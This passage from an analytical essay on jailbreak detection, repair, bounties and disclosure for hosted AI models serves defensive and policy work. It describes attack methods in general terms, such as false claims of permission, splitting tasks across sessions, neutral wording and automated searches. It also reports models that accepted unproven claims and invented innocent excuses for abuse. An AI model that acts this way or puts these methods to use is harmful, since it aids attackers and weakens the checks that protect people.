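This estimate can go out of date after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The expected harm rises gradually, because attackers still need time to finish their projects, and in the example it crosses the company's limit after three months. The company promises to repair the safeguards, or restrict access if that fails, within a month of noticing the rising risk. It would therefore have up to two months to notice.

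The hypothetical company also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. If it notices a jailbreak on the first day, a novice who can use three answers a day gets about three answers before the jailbreak stops working. At that rate, the novice would need 20 jailbreaks to get 60 answers. Sangfor's 16-hour rounds suggest that daily retraining is just about possible for a small classifier, but retraining a company's main model every day would be much harder.

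The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the model's parameters as highly uncertain. The model's attackers are all novices, so the result doesn't cover a skilled criminal group. I would trust the numbers less than the underlying argument that the response has to be fast compared with the attacker's project, and that some projects are slow.

### The case for repair

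A provider that hosts its own model can repair it for everyone at once. Makers of ordinary software often have to wait for each user to install an update, and attackers can keep exploiting machines that haven't been updated.

But a repair protects only the provider's own model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. Everyone's security then depends heavily on the least protected capable model that attackers can reach. This objection is strongest when several models can do the same dangerous thing. If only the best-defended models can do it, attackers don't yet have a weaker one to switch to.

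Part of the case for repair is that repairs only have to hold long enough for defenders to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so strong safeguards on today's best models can only delay misuse. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and its report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Software companies, for example, can use that time to find and fix flaws in their own products with the new models.

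Another argument is that each fix forces attackers to search for a new jailbreak. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, this lost time deters most novices. CNAS also thinks that developers can make attacks very difficult in practice.

Attackers can spare one another the search for a jailbreak by sharing those they find. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a forum user who posted a complete jailbreak file with a demonstration and instructions. However, the provider's staff can read the same forums, so sharing a jailbreak probably shortens the time it works.

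OpenAI emphasises that severe harm takes many steps. On this view, a jailbreak that works on Monday is of little use if it fails on Wednesday, when the project is half done. The best counterargument is that attackers can keep what the model has already produced. If it has written most of an attack program by Wednesday, a person with some skill or a weaker model may be able to finish it.

### The case against repair

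Nobody can fix a jailbreak they don't know about. 0DIN argues that the one jailbreak that goes viral matters less than the dozens that work unnoticed. In the exposure model, the unnoticed ones take 200 days to detect, so a faster fix barely reduces exposure to them.

An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private still has to send it to the provider's servers to use it on a hosted model. A monitor may flag one of the answers, or staff may find the jailbreak later in stored conversations. This works well against people who use a jailbreak heavily but poorly against someone who uses one rarely and gets past every safeguard, because the provider has a record of the attack but no reason to look at it.

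A second problem is that computers can now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. CNAS thinks the automated method that the UK institute published in February 2026 began a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the security company Gray Swan AI, discusses AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning. He also discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on the leading ones.

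This kind of transfer weakens one of the provider's advantages, the ability to detect an attacker's search. An automated search on the provider's service may send thousands of suspicious requests, which could get the account banned, but a search on an open model runs on the attacker's computer, where the provider can't see it.

Providers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6. OpenAI has more computing power than most attackers and can inspect its own safeguards. But it has to find nearly all the jailbreaks that matter, while an attacker needs only one. OpenAI ran a very large search before launch, and the UK institute still found more jailbreaks.

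Variants also take little effort to make, so a provider that blocks one prompt at a time will always be behind. The remedy is to repair the weakness that the variants share. After government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations in coded form, Anthropic says it redesigned its safeguards instead of just patching the exploit. A redesign takes longer than a patch but allows fewer new jailbreaks, which is the trade-off in the third row of the table.

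The hardest objection to answer is that some harms require only one successful jailbreak. In the best case in the table's first two rows, where detection and repair take one day each, at least one jailbreak works 6% of the time. That is more than 20 days a year, and someone who needs a single answer can use any of those days. Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. They also leave open what to do about attacks that take less time than a repair.

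For these harms, a provider has to rely on measures in place before the first attack, such as keeping a wide safety margin or giving only vetted users access to the capability, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6.

### Are jailbreaks getting harder to find?

The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the useful measure is how long finding one takes. Its report compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biology. On the second, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new one.

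Biology is among the best-defended subjects, though. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the institute reports that getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

The gains seem to come from work on safeguards rather than automatically from smarter models. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

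Results from 2026 are harder to place on this trend. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour cyber jailbreak, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. CNAS reports that the institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to long tasks with many exchanges within days.

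Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes needed in 2025 for subjects other than biology, even though the testers had since gained better tools. This suggests that cyber safeguards improved considerably, but the tests covered different requests and gave the testers different access, so they don't support a precise estimate of the trend.

FAR.AI measured cost instead of time and attacked four models under the same conditions. Its software automatically combined elements of known jailbreaks into several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

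| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The gap between the models is good evidence that investment in safeguards works, since FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that other companies already use. The $14,000 figure offers limited reassurance, because the novices in the safety case have up to $30,000 and the UK institute found jailbreaks in both of the stronger models by other means. FAR.AI reports that, for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

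0DIN's counts of working jailbreaks suggest the same conclusion. They fell from 130 to 11 over three Claude models, though the last count may be too low because Anthropic's shutdown cut the test of Fable 5 short. 0DIN sells security testing, so it has a reason to stress that jailbreaks still work, but its own figures show a large improvement.

Attackers do better when they adapt their prompts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked on either model, and that most of the successful attacks came from methods that keep adjusting the prompt. Defenders seem to be ahead on known jailbreaks, but they and attackers are much more evenly matched on new ones.

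### What real attackers do

Most of this evidence comes from testers who are paid to be inventive. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of prompts that real attackers had typed. The attackers had used AI coding tools, which store conversation logs on the user's computer, and Talos had collected many of these logs.

The attackers usually just claimed to have permission, for example by saying that they owned the target computers or were taking part in a security competition, and the models often accepted this without proof. Other attackers split a risky project across several sessions and files, and one platform described its tasks in neutral language so that the models wouldn't recognise their purpose. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and the attackers hardly needed the kind of jailbreaks that testers look for.

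An attacker with little programming knowledge asked a model for a tool to flood websites with traffic, saying it was for testing defences on a home network, and the model helped. Later, as the attacker connected what seemed to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions, the model objected repeatedly. The case supports both sides of the argument about long tasks, because the objections made further work slow and frustrating for someone who couldn't fix the program alone, but they began only after the model had delivered the basic tool.

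In another case, a model objected to a plan to send bulk email to people who had never signed up. When the sender claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the company's own site, the model dropped its objection and even offered an innocent explanation for evidence against this claim. The models in Yong and Bach's study similarly invented excuses for harmful requests.

Fast repair doesn't help much when an attacker falsely claims to have permission, because there is no new trick to detect. The same claim will keep working unless the provider changes what it accepts. A policy edit could tell a monitor to disregard unproven claims of ownership, but it would also block many people who do own the server they are asking about and can't easily prove it. Checking users' identities, as OpenAI and others do for their most permissive settings, deals with the problem more directly.

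Talos watched one attacker abandon a model with safeguards after it refused a task and switch to an uncensored version, which completed it. FAR.AI predicts this behaviour, but one case doesn't show how common it is.

The sample is also biased, because Talos could study only attackers careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them. More careful attackers may use better jailbreaks, or they may not need jailbreaks either. Talos says the problem wasn't specific to one model or platform, but it doesn't report success rates for each model, so readers can't tell from the study whether the newest safeguards would have stopped the attackers it studied.

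### Finding jailbreaks sooner

A bounty pays people to report jailbreaks that they might otherwise keep, publish or sell. 0DIN's bounty pays according to severity and impact, and Gray Swan has attracted more than 15,000 people to break AI systems for prize money. The company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case goes further and buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

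The exposure model gives a rough estimate of how much a bounty could help. In the earlier example, one jailbreak in ten went unseen for 200 days, and the chance of an open jailbreak was 52% with a one-day fix. If a bounty uncovered half of those unseen jailbreaks within a day, the chance would fall to 33%. Without the bounty, an instant fix would lower the chance by only two percentage points.

A person who plans to use a jailbreak for an attack is unlikely to sell it to the provider for a bounty. The bounty can still help if someone else finds the same jailbreak and reports it, because the fix also stops the attacker from using it. A second discovery like this is more likely for jailbreaks that are easy to find than for those that took an expert months.

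Private testing can find the harder jailbreaks. The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as ongoing and not tied to a single launch. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with British and American government testers. They reported, among other things, that hidden instructions could get past its early classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Because the testers report privately, the provider can start the repair before most attackers know about the weakness.

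Companies can also warn one another about jailbreaks, which helps when a jailbreak found on one model works on others. A second company that would have needed 10 days to notice the jailbreak could start its repair on the day the warning arrives. CNAS proposes that the US government organise this sharing. Two agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would also meet the companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

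Sharing a working jailbreak has its own risk, because each additional person who knows it could leak it. The companies that receive a warning also have different safeguards, and some will take longer than others to act.

### What a published fix reveals

Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a software flaw, or from the patch itself. Announcing that a jailbreak has been fixed can help them in a similar way. If the bookshop announces that its chatbot no longer reveals endings as crossword solutions, readers learn that puzzles used to work. Some will try riddles, and others will try crosswords on a rival shop's chatbot.

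The bookshop can wait to disclose the weakness until the fix is active for all its customers, which a software maker usually can't do. The remaining risks are then mostly attacks on other companies with the same weakness and variants that the fix missed. Staying silent doesn't completely hide the fix, because an attacker whose prompt stops working knows that something has changed.

Security researchers have long held that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, as Anthropic notes. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks. Thousands of organisations may need to know about a flaw in software they run, but only a few companies can repair a jailbreak in a hosted model, and researchers can tell those companies privately. Software flaws are also easier to fix completely than jailbreaks, so a published description of one is less useful to attackers.

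A provider can publish the date of each repair while withholding the working prompt and the monitor's exact policy, which are the parts most useful to attackers. The dates would help attackers very little, and outsiders could use them to measure D and R instead of assuming them.
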